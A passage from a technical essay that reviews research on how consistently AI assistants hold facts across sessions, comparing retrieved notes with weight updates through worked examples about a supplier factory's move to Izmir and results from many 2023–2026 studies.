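Kotawala could detect incoherence without knowing which forecasts were right, because the probabilities of exclusive outcomes have to add up to 1. Most of what an office assistant learns doesn't come as sets of exclusive outcomes. To find out whether the assistant in Hamburg has a single belief about its supplier, a tester must ask about the factory in several sessions and compare the answers. The answers may agree but all be out of date, or they may conflict even though each was correct when given.

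### Four cases and three measures

Suppose the tester asks in four sessions, on delivery, customs, insurance and travel, where the pump housings come from. An assistant with a stable belief answers "Izmir" every time. An assistant that never learned of the move answers "Rotterdam" every time and is just as consistent. Another retrieves the note about the move in only two sessions, so its answer depends on the wording of the request. If the factory moves halfway through the test, an assistant that hears about it has a good reason to change its answer.

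Three simple measures treat these cases differently:

1. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of contexts in which the answers match. With n contexts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. The share of facts right in every context counts a fact only if the assistant never gets it wrong.
3. The probability violation is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|, where the tester asks for p(A) in one session and p(not A) in another.

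In the table, A is the claim that the factory is in Izmir. The tester asks for p(A) in the customs session and p(not A) in the travel session. Each assistant gives a probability of 0.95 to the city it believes is correct at the time and 0.05 to the other.

| Case | Delivery | Customs | Insurance | Travel | Pairwise agreement | Right in every context | Probability violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
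| Stable belief | Izmir | Izmir | Izmir | Izmir | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Stable ignorance | Rotterdam | Rotterdam | Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 1 | No | 0 |
| Note found in two sessions | Izmir | Izmir | Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.33 | No | 0.90 |
| Factory moves after two sessions | Rotterdam | Rotterdam | Izmir | Izmir | 0.33 | Yes | 0.90 |

Agreement and the probability violation don't distinguish belief from ignorance. They also don't show whether an answer changed for a good reason or because the system missed a note. Checking whether every answer is right makes both distinctions, but the tester has to know what the right answer was at the time of each session.

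Agreement can also fall while integration improves. As the number of sessions in which the assistant gives the right city rises from 0 to all 4, agreement goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and back to 1. A memory system that helps with half of the relevant tasks would score lower on this measure than no memory.

The share of facts an assistant gets right in every context depends heavily on how many contexts are tested, so scores from tests with different numbers of contexts aren't comparable. An assistant that is right 90% of the time, independently in each context, gets 66% of facts right in every context when there are four and 35% when there are ten.

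### Checking probabilities without knowing the answers

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) extend the probability check to many related claims by calculating the largest profit that a Dutch book against the model could guarantee. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334. Spreading that difference over three equal bets gives a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar of potential payout.

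Fifteen models answered questions about stock returns, each in a separate session, as happens when an assistant gets questions on different days. The average profit guaranteed to someone betting against a model's answers ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant details in the prompt raised incoherence up to tenfold. A news headline about the company also raised it, so even relevant information can make a model's answers less consistent. Like any Dutch book test, though, the measure doesn't detect ignorance that stays consistent across sessions.

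To test whether a model changes its mind justifiably, researchers need a standard for how far the evidence should move a belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built an invented world of proteins in which a program can calculate the correct probabilities after each experiment. They measured how far models' stated probabilities were from the correct ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in cases that had a formula, and they remained consistent over ten or more observations. When they could run code, they also came close in cases without an exact formula.

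These models were given all the evidence, so the experiment measured how well they updated within one context, not whether they carried a conclusion into another. In a separate part of the study, Filbry and colleagues compared answers from separate chats with answers from a single chat. This comparison can help distinguish a model that reasons badly about probability from one whose beliefs change between sessions.

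### The same question in different words

Many tests of consistency only reword a question. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, used about 21,800 facts, such as the city where the painter Anne Redpath died. They worded each fact in several ways, such as "passed away in" and "life ended in", and had the model choose an answer from a fixed list. They mainly studied Atlas, a small model that reads 20 retrieved Wikipedia passages before it answers.

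| What Atlas could read | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy in one standard wording | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Passages retrieved separately for each wording | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| The same relevant passages for every wording | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| The same irrelevant passages for every wording | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Retrieval made Atlas both more consistent and more accurate. Atlas has 330 million parameters, yet its agreement score was slightly higher than the 0.71 of LLaMA-65B, a far larger model without retrieval. Comparing Atlas with and without passages is somewhat unfair, since its developers trained it to use them, but BERT-large, which never used retrieval, also scored 0.60. Giving Atlas the same passages for every wording helped only if the passages were relevant, and even then its answer sometimes changed with the wording. Although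 its accuracy was 0.80, it was right in every wording for only 42% of facts.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) repeats this kind of test with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on six sets of questions. Two wordings of the same question typically retrieved document sets that overlapped by only 27% to 52%. Giving the model the same documents for both wordings removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement between its answers, as scored by a language model. The rest came from the answering model's sensitivity to wording. The paper then updates the model's weights by rewarding it for giving matching answers to different wordings, which made it more consistent without making it less accurate.

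These tests reword a question but keep its subject, so they don't cover requests like the travel budget, which contain little that the search can use to find the relevant memory.

### An irrelevant sentence before the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question alone and change what comes before it. For example, they precede a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 with the remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The remark is on the same topic but contains no information about the answer. They sample 30 answers without such a sentence and 30 with one, and define Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, as

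C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. They tested 16 models on six benchmarks and another ten on high-school statistics questions only.

C3 predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct. The test statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On arithmetic problems, C3 reached 0.917, compared with 0.861 for self-consistency, which measures agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. On hard factual questions, the figures were 0.823 and 0.792. On the statistics questions, C3 reached only 0.597. That benchmark included a cluster of questions that models answered wrongly but consistently, an example of stable ignorance that Wu and colleagues label "biased".

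Another limitation is that C3 detects whether irrelevant text shifts a model's answers but doesn't measure whether the model has settled on one. If a model answers "Izmir" half the time and "Rotterdam" half the time, with or without the added sentence, the two distributions are the same and C3 is 1, even though about half of all pairs of answers would conflict. Wu and colleagues also tested only what models had learned in their original training, so the results don't compare ways of adding new facts.

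### The facts around a fact

Integration concerns related questions as well as repeated ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions for each, on matters that the fact presupposes, implies or is associated with. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for the m related questions. Suppose an assistant always gives the right city for the factory and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time. Their ordinary average is 0.75, but the score is only

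1 × (1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.55

because multiplication penalises a single weak answer heavily. The score still compares each answer with a known correct one, not with the other answers. Two wrong answers that fit together count no better than two that conflict.

Neighbour scores helped predict how well correct answers would hold up against misleading context, which repeated questioning alone had missed. Qwen3 answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when the context contained misleading material. In more detailed tests, this material came from other agents who agreed on a wrong answer, or from sources that seemed authoritative. When it came from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the facts with the highest neighbour scores and by 28.8% on those with the lowest. Three other models showed similar gaps.

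Xu and colleagues then tried to train this stability into the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on many wordings of 100 facts that were new to it, then made two copies of the resulting model. A frozen copy answered each question without added text, while the other received the same question after related or irrelevant text and was trained to give the same answer. This "structure-aware training" raised average accuracy under misleading contexts to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. Without interference, accuracy was 93.0% with structure-aware training and 85.4% with the ordinary method.

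The result shows that how a developer trains a fact affects how well it survives a change of context, but it comes from one model and a small set of facts. The study did not test a version that kept the facts in notes, and it left out facts that change over time. In its stress tests the contrary information was always misleading, so the model was right to resist it. But an assistant must also accept a true report that its supplier has moved again, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make errors harder to correct.

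### Beliefs that change over many sessions

The benchmark in *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. In these histories, a user's views on health, politics, personal values or products change with new evidence, contradict earlier statements or stay the same. After each session, the model estimates the user's views on scales from −1 to 1. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models from 2024, once with only the current session and once with five retrieved earlier sessions as well.

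Their measure of justified revision is

1 − (error in the new estimate) / (size of the real change)

If a user's support for a treatment drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the model estimates 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.83. A model that still reports 0.8 scores 0, so this measure penalises models whose estimates stay the same because they missed the change. Retrieval raised the average score by 0.09 and GPT-4o's score from 0.71 to 0.83. It also helped models detect contradictions.

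Retrieval hardly affected the score for drift, which is meant to detect a model that changes its estimate without new evidence. GPT-4o's score went from 0.63 to 0.61 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.79 to 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that retrieval gives a model access to old beliefs without improving its judgement about them. But their formula doesn't support much of a conclusion. It compares the direction of change in the model's estimate with the direction of change in the user's real view. If the user's view stays the same, the comparison gives zero and the model gets a perfect score, however much its estimate has moved. A model that correctly follows a slight shift in the user's view gets a lower score.

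BeliefShift also measures how well a model tracks what someone else believes, but it doesn't measure whether the model acts on that knowledge. None of the tested systems learned about the user through weight updates.

### Studies that compare notes with training

The best evidence on the two kinds of memory would come from giving the same model the same facts, once in notes and once through weight updates, and comparing how consistent it is across contexts. No published study seems to have done this, but several have compared accuracy this way.

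*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested versions of the model Qwen3.5-9B on the simulated histories of eight users. One version searched a store of notes. Another had the benchmark's own correct notes in its context, to approximate perfect memory. A third had no notes but used a LoRA adapter trained to reproduce the answers the model gave when it could read the notes. The figures are percentages of correct answers soon after the model received the information.

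| Type of question | Ordinary retrieval | Correct notes in context | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 33.8 | 74.3 | 54.3 |
| Facts that had changed | 26.6 | 57.4 | 29.8 |
| Combining several facts | 10.1 | 40.5 | 24.1 |
| Generalisation and application | 22.5 | 34.4 | 44.1 |
| Things the user never mentioned | 89.1 | 77.0 | 81.7 |
| All questions, including other types | 47.8 | 64.0 | 59.9 |

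The row on generalisation and application is the most relevant to belief integration. Training scored higher there than even the correct notes, which suggests that having a fact in the context doesn't ensure that a model applies it. But correct notes were clearly better for combining facts and handling changes. The training method also mattered a lot, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same material scored only 36.9% overall. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the score for training had fallen to 32.4% and the score for retrieval only to 40.1%.

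Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, found a sharper contrast in a test on 50 invented users. With a separate adapter for each user, the assistant recalled 73.7% of the facts in that user's history, compared with 35.3% with retrieval. When a question concerned something absent from the history, the assistant correctly said so 99.0% of the time with retrieval and 8.7% with the adapter. An instruction to admit ignorance raised the adapter figure to 53.3%. A test of integration therefore needs questions about things the assistant never learned, or it will miss invented beliefs. Deng also reports on "behavioral consistency", but the term there means imitating a user's writing style.

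O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) provide the best set of questions in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets colder, and compared a model with no knowledge of a fact, one with the fact in its prompt and one trained on it. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example to work out whether a container made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen. They also trained a model on 20 facts in sequence and retested the earlier ones. The study had no search system, so it doesn't measure how often a fact would have reached the prompt.

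Other comparisons have favoured external memory. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) reports that, over sequences of 10 to 100 changes, retrieval with reasoning outperformed methods that edit facts in the weights, but retrieving more facts sometimes disturbed answers to unrelated questions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 benchmark in which external memory also beat weight updates.

All these studies mainly report averages over questions, which can conceal large differences in consistency. Suppose two systems are asked about four facts in four contexts, and each answers 75% of the 16 questions correctly. One may answer correctly about three facts in every context and never about the fourth, while the other may get each fact wrong in one context. The first system is then right in every context about 75% of the facts, and the second about none.

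### A matched experiment

A direct test would start with several hundred invented facts that no model could already know, and give them to one base model in four ways:

| Version | How it receives a fact | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No update | It doesn't | How often guessing succeeds |
| Ordinary retrieval | A note in a store, which a search may or may not return | The system as people would use it |
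| Perfect retrieval | The right note in every context where it matters | How well the model uses a note it has |
| Training | A weight update, with no notes | How widely the trained fact has an effect |

A fifth version with both notes and training would test the weaker claim that weight updates improve a good retrieval system. All versions should get similar amounts of computation.

Each fact needs near and distant questions. For the supplier, a near question asks for the factory's address, a more distant one asks for a customs form, and the most distant asks for a travel budget without mentioning suppliers. The tester should also ask about the other supplier, which is still in Rotterdam, as a control. These questions mainly measure how far the fact spreads, while a test of belief depth measures how firmly a model holds a trained claim when challenged.

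Some disagreement will be random, as Kotawala found when running the same model several times. The tester should repeat each question in an identical context and compare agreement within contexts with agreement across them. If the assistant gives matching answers 90% of the time when the context is identical and 60% when the task changes, context accounts for roughly 30 percentage points of the disagreement.

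The tester would then add at least 100 more facts to each version and repeat all the questions. This would measure backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier knowledge. Some of the new facts should replace old ones, such as by moving the factory from Izmir to Gdańsk, so that a version that still gives the old answer loses points.

Suppose ordinary retrieval gets 30% of facts right in every context, perfect retrieval gets 70%, and training gets 50%. Search failures would then account for the 40-point gap between ordinary and perfect retrieval, and training would close half of it. Better search could in principle close all of it, which would count against the claim that integration requires weight changes. If training scored 85% instead, it would provide something that retrieving notes couldn't, even with perfect search. Training's advantage would have to last through the later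 updates to be much use to the company in Hamburg.

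## Whether selective retrieval makes beliefs depend on context

An assistant with fixed weights can act on a fact in one session and ignore it in the next because its search found a stored note about it only the first time. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this difference can be. In one of its 125 tests, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many sessions later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer. One memory system named the allergy when asked and then recommended macarons.

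Four faults can leave an assistant with the wrong belief. The search can miss a relevant record, return one that doesn't apply, or return only one of two records that conflict. The system can also distort a record by repeatedly summarising its notes, so that even a successful search returns something false.

### Relevance without resemblance

Li and colleagues put each fact in the middle of a long conversation history and let 38 more sessions pass. They then asked one direct question about the fact and one indirect question that depended on it. The best retrieval setup answered 97.6% of the direct questions correctly, but only 16.0% of the indirect ones. When the researchers put the fact in the context themselves, the same model, GPT-5-mini, answered 84.0% of the indirect questions correctly. The systems had stored the facts and the model could apply them, but none of the six memory systems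 retrieved the fact into the context for more than 12.0% of the indirect questions.

A similarity search scores the notes before the language model reads them, and only the language model contains the information about what goes into a macaron. Using vectors with eight times as many dimensions helped the search a little, probably because they captured more of the associations found in ordinary text, but most of the gap remained.

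The 16.0% is the success rate on a selected set of tests, not on ordinary requests. Li and colleagues began with 1,000 candidate tests and discarded 700 in which the fact and the question looked too similar. They also tested only one distant use of each fact, often in health or safety, and didn't penalise needless warnings. Still, one system recalled every fact on request but applied only 9.6% of them, so good recall is weak evidence of belief integration.

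The owner's request for next year's travel budget presents the same difficulty, and last year's budget, which includes trips to Rotterdam, adds another because it closely resembles the request. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) describes pairs of memories in which one resembles the query but isn't enough for a good answer, while the other looks unrelated but is logically important. The first can keep the search from finding the second. The assistant would then have a plausible basis for a wrong budget and no sign that anything was missing.

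Finding a note on the right subject may not be enough either, because the note may be too vague. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returns a note with the vaguer claim that she writes "only during certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answers "Maybe", but the correct answer is no.

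### When a conclusion needs five notes

Suppose the travel budget depends on five notes: how often the engineer inspects the factory, how long each visit lasts, where the factory is, which class of flight the company pays for, and its limit on hotel prices. If the search finds each note with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five reach the context is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

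The model would therefore have the complete set for 59% of requests. Raising that to 90% would require the search to find each note about 98% of the time.

Treating the five retrievals as independent is a simplification. A search may find or miss notes in the same supplier file together, and if it always did so with all five, the set would be complete 90% of the time. But a search returns a limited number of records, so one note can also take another's place. If no two notes were ever missing at once, each would be absent from a different 10% of requests, and the set would be complete only 50% of the time. The true figure lies between 50% and 90%, however the retrievals depend on one another.

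Equal probabilities are also unrealistic. If the search finds each of four notes 98% of the time but the note about Izmir only 30% of the time, the chance of finding all five, again assuming independence, is 0.98⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.28.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) makes the general point that relevance is a property of each record, while an answer depends on the whole set retrieved. In its example, an agent needs two memories about photography to work out that five days passed between two events. The search returns only one of them, along with other photography notes, and the agent replies about selling an old tripod.

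Retrieval will usually omit different notes for different requests, so the same store can lead to incompatible conclusions. This is how the assistant in the earlier example gave the same delivery a probability of 0.7 in one session and 0.4 in another.

### Memories that don't apply

Retrieving more records makes a complete set more likely, but it also brings in more irrelevant material. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such material changes what an agent does. It uses 105 scenarios in which an agent fills in the settings of a professional software tool. The scenarios combine five personal traits, such as impatience and thrift, with seven fields, including healthcare and finance. In one, the agent should choose a comprehensive data check when merging a large product catalogue, but its memories include the user's habit of skimming novels.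 An agent that chooses the quick check has applied that habit where it doesn't belong.

The researchers ran each scenario without memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones. They measured the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

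In the main experiment, Dabas and colleagues put every memory directly into the context, so retrieval didn't cause the drift. The drift persisted when three widely used memory frameworks selected what to store and retrieve. These frameworks often omitted the circumstances in which the user had expressed a preference, so a remark about leisure reading could reach the model as a general instruction.

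The figures describe a worst case because a language model revised the scenarios over as many as four attempts to maximize drift. The study doesn't estimate how often drift occurs in normal use. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary. When the researchers replaced the memories with ones about the same trait from other scenarios, the excess over neutral memories fell from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

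Dabas and colleagues tried two defences. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of degraded settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories. A filter that used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each memory was relevant worked much better at first, removing every biased memory in the 105 scenarios.

They then tried the filter on 50 harder cases, where seeing why a memory mattered took several steps. For example, a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer probably wants vegetarian meals. In these cases the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. If a search finds such a memory 90% of the time and the filter then keeps it 61% of the time, the memory reaches the model only about 55% of the time. Because a filter also has to judge relevance, it can reintroduce the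 misses that a longer list of results was meant to prevent.

### How surrounding text moves an answer

Even a single sentence can change an answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied a tendency called entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to produce text that is already in its context. They measured it as

average log p(token | sentence, question) − average log p(token | question)

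where the tokens are those of the added sentence. They found the effect across 26 models from seven families. On questions about opinions, it fell from 3.91 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 for the largest they tested. Even in the larger model, a typical token of the sentence became about 28 times as likely.

Liu and Chu also tested whether the added text made answers less accurate. For example, they added either "Paris is part of France", which is true but irrelevant, or "Tokyo is part of France", which is false, before asking which country Tokyo is in. The table shows their average results for three base models, which were trained only to continue text, and for versions of the same models trained to follow instructions.

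| Added sentence | Base models | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| True but irrelevant | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| False | 29.9% | 63.0% |

Assistants are instruction-tuned, so the right-hand column is more relevant. An irrelevant sentence lowered those models' scores by about 4 percentage points. The larger drop from a false sentence is harder to interpret, because a model that uses notes is supposed to rely on them over its training. The note about Izmir also contradicts anything the weights contain about Rotterdam. The models in the study had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current assistants.

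Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied much longer contexts. They recorded a model's position on a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to 51 political survey questions after reading long texts, some close to 80,000 words. When the models had to act by choosing a tool or an option that implied a position, GPT-5's choices also changed in 40.6% of cases after debate, and Grok 4's in 23.3% after reading.

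Web research had less effect on stated positions, at 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Retrieved notes are also usually short, so they may resemble the research condition more than the reading condition.

In a smaller test, the researchers masked the sentences most similar to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers before any masking and between 83.3% and 90.0% with up to 200 sentences masked. Removing the passages that most resemble a question may therefore do little to keep the answer from changing.

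These percentages count every change of position, including any that a good argument would justify. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long they would last. The questions were about morality, safety and politics, and an assistant's belief about a factory's address may well be steadier.

### Two versions of one fact

A store that keeps old records can also return the wrong version of a fact. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a runner's best time over five kilometres was 27:12 and is now 25:50. The old time appears plainly in an early message and the new one only in passing, so a search for the runner's best time tends to return 27:12. Similarly, the owner in Hamburg mentioned Izmir while drafting an email, so a search could easily rank an older document titled "Supplier addresses" above that mention.

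*MoM* proposes to settle such conflicts when the system writes a record. The system keeps one current value for each item, along with earlier values and their sources. If a user raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000 and later withdraws the change as a mistake, the system can restore the old figure. BeliefMem instead retrieves both versions, with a probability for each.

Correcting a stored memory doesn't ensure that a model uses the correction. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 conflicts between old and new information. Models could recognise that a memory was outdated and still fail to apply the new one. They also tended to accept questions that assumed the old information was true, such as "Which train should our engineer take to the factory in Rotterdam?" when the factory is no longer there. Changes were especially hard to handle when they made other stored facts obsolete,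 as when a supplier's move makes an old note about delivery times wrong.

### Summaries of summaries

Many systems repeatedly shorten their notes to save space, which can distort their meaning. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food", the next to "loves very spicy food", and the assistant ends up recommending wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli.

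Lam and colleagues propose a framework, SSGM, that keeps an unalterable log of the original conversations and periodically corrects the working notes against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites can add up to Tε. Correcting the notes every N rewrites limits the accumulated error to about Nε, plus whatever error the correction itself leaves. With ε = 0.002, for example, 200 rewrites could add an error of 0.4, but if the notes were corrected every ten rewrites, at most 0.02 could accumulate between corrections. They present this as theory and report no experiments testing it.

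Measurements of the loss vary a great deal:

- *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave a coding agent ten facts once and deleted the source. After 108 rounds of summarising, none was left in the summary. Partway through, one of the agent's own searches happened to bring all ten back. They survived two more summaries and then disappeared again.
- In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), three rounds of summarising preserved 36.8% of what a model had learned from conversations, and 31.5% of facts about particular events.
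- *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a structured store through 20 rounds of consolidation, about ten times as many as the system normally uses. Retention of rare facts fell by only 12–13%.
- In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models kept 92–100% of the values they had calculated after every rewrite.

The studies used different material and different kinds of store, which probably explains much of the variation. Losses can also compound. A system that lost a random 8% of its facts at each rewrite would have about 43% of them left after ten rewrites.

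*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that separated the effect of rewriting from the quality of the material. The researchers used 19 abstract visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They gave the model correct solutions and had it write general lessons from them. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in a single pass, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it revised them after each puzzle.

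In a longer test on similar puzzles, the model's accuracy was 76.6% when it kept the original records, 64.0% when it could add or delete lessons but not edit them, and 43.2% when it rewrote its lessons in place. These lessons were about solving puzzles, so the figures may not apply to facts such as a factory's location, but they suggest that editing old lessons caused much of the drop in accuracy.

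Errors can also enter when a system first writes a note. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 391 notes written by two memory systems and found that the earlier conversation didn't support 78 of them, or 20%. For instance, a system might record that a user moved to Boston because of a new job, when the user had mentioned the move and the job but hadn't connected them. Three models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers accepted most of the unsupported notes.

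Keeping the originals lets a system go back and correct such mistakes. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a small experiment in which memory that could recover discarded details did better than memory of the same size that couldn't, and the gap grew as the memory was reused. But keeping original conversations also gives the search more to look through, so preventing drift this way can make the search more likely to miss relevant memories.

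### Better search, longer contexts and more reasoning

Defenders of retrieval can reply that these are faults of immature systems. For missed records, we can check this fairly directly with the InMind tests, because researchers have tried several remedies on the same 125 indirect questions, always using GPT-5-mini to answer them.

| How the model got its information | Correct use of the fact |
|---|---|
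| One search by similarity (best result) | 16.0% |
| Up to 15 steps of planning and searching (best result) | 7.2% |
| A profile of up to 200 lines in every context | 68.8% |
| A usefulness score for every stored exchange | 76.0% |
| The relevant fact placed in the context | 84.0% |

Repeated searching didn't help because each new query went to the same kind of index. If a user asks about using lilies as a centrepiece, an agent could search for dangers lilies might pose to this user and still miss a note about the user's cat. To find the note, it has to recall that lilies are toxic to cats and then search for a pet. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, might make more of these connections.

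The profile worked far better because the model could read it alongside the question, but a profile helps only if it contains the right fact. MemoryOS, one of the six memory systems, also shows the model a profile, but it reached only 14.4% because the profile rarely contained the decisive fact. A longer context would fit more facts, but it would also include more irrelevant text that could influence the answer.

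The newest result comes from *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers. It used a model adapted from a language model to estimate the probability that each stored exchange would help answer the question, instead of measuring similarity. Out of 241 exchanges, this method ranked the right one first for 84.8% of questions and in the top five for 92.0%. That closed most of the gap between ordinary search and having the fact in the context.

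Scoring all 241 exchanges cost about $0.008 per question, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of records. At the same price per record, a company with 100,000 records would pay about $3.46 for every question. A cheap similarity search could shorten the list first, but it would discard the records this method is meant to find.

Jetriever also scores each record separately, so it may miss that the note about Izmir matters to a travel budget only in combination with the note about inspections. In a second benchmark, where later facts had replaced some earlier ones, answers using Jetriever were correct on all six questions about a single fact, but on only one of seven that required combining several. A system could read the note about inspections first and then search again, as Panini does when it follows chains of facts, but the tests of Jetriever didn't include this.

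### What belongs to retrieval as such

If a store is small enough to read in full, or the developer has enough compute to score every record for every question, missed records are mostly a fault of present systems. With a larger store, the system has to leave out most records before the model has considered them together with the request, and some of those records will be relevant for reasons that only the model could have worked out. This limit is inherent to retrieval, although better methods can raise the store size at which it begins to matter.

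The other faults have different causes. Drift comes from rewriting notes, and a system that keeps the originals can correct it. Conflicts between old and new records come largely from how records are kept, though no record-keeping rule identifies every other belief that a change affects. Sensitivity to irrelevant text comes from how models process their context. Liu and Chu roughly halved entrainment by switching off 2–4% of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. An assistant that learned through weight updates would still process a context before every answer, so it could have the same weakness, even if it needed fewer notes.

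GPT-5-mini also misused 16% of the InMind facts that were in its context, and better retrieval can't correct those errors. Training might correct them, because Fang and colleagues found that a trained adapter outperformed correct notes on questions about applying what a model had learned.

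## How far a change to the weights spreads

An assistant can use a fact in its weights without searching for it, but the fact may still not affect something the training text doesn't cover, such as next year's travel budget. Since 2023, researchers have tested how far a trained fact affects answers beyond the sentences used to train it. One of the earliest results was that a model trained on a fact in one word order may fail to use it in another.

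### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another 30. They included 30 wordings of each fact, then tested whether the model could give the description from the name and the name from the description.

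| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested on facts in reverse order, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Using larger models, changing the training settings, and adding examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

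The loss function helps to explain this. For a sentence that begins with the composer's name, the loss includes the term

−log p(title | name)

but not −log p(name | title). A person who believes the sentence can answer both questions from one belief. For the network they are two separate predictions, and a change to the weights that improves one need not improve the other.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. When they asked it to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time.

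The gap between direct and reverse questions is much smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of answers to direct questions and 74% to reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested, so the models seem to have the association but can't always recall it when asked in reverse. Letting models reason before answering narrowed the gap. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning helps partly because the model first writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to recall.

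Well-known facts appear on the web in many forms, but a small company's supplier may be named in only a few documents, always with the two names in the same order. The training method matters more for facts like that. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to word order and finds that training on both orders largely removes them. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from almost zero to 50% by changing the training data.

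A model that gets better at answering in both directions may still have stored two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which can teach both directions. On reversals involving Berglund's invented celebrities, one model reached 86.4% accuracy and another 45.0%. But when the researchers never hid the name, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to 0%. The network's internal signals for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, as if it had stored two entries. If the supplier moved again, a developer might have to correct both.

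### Combining two trained facts

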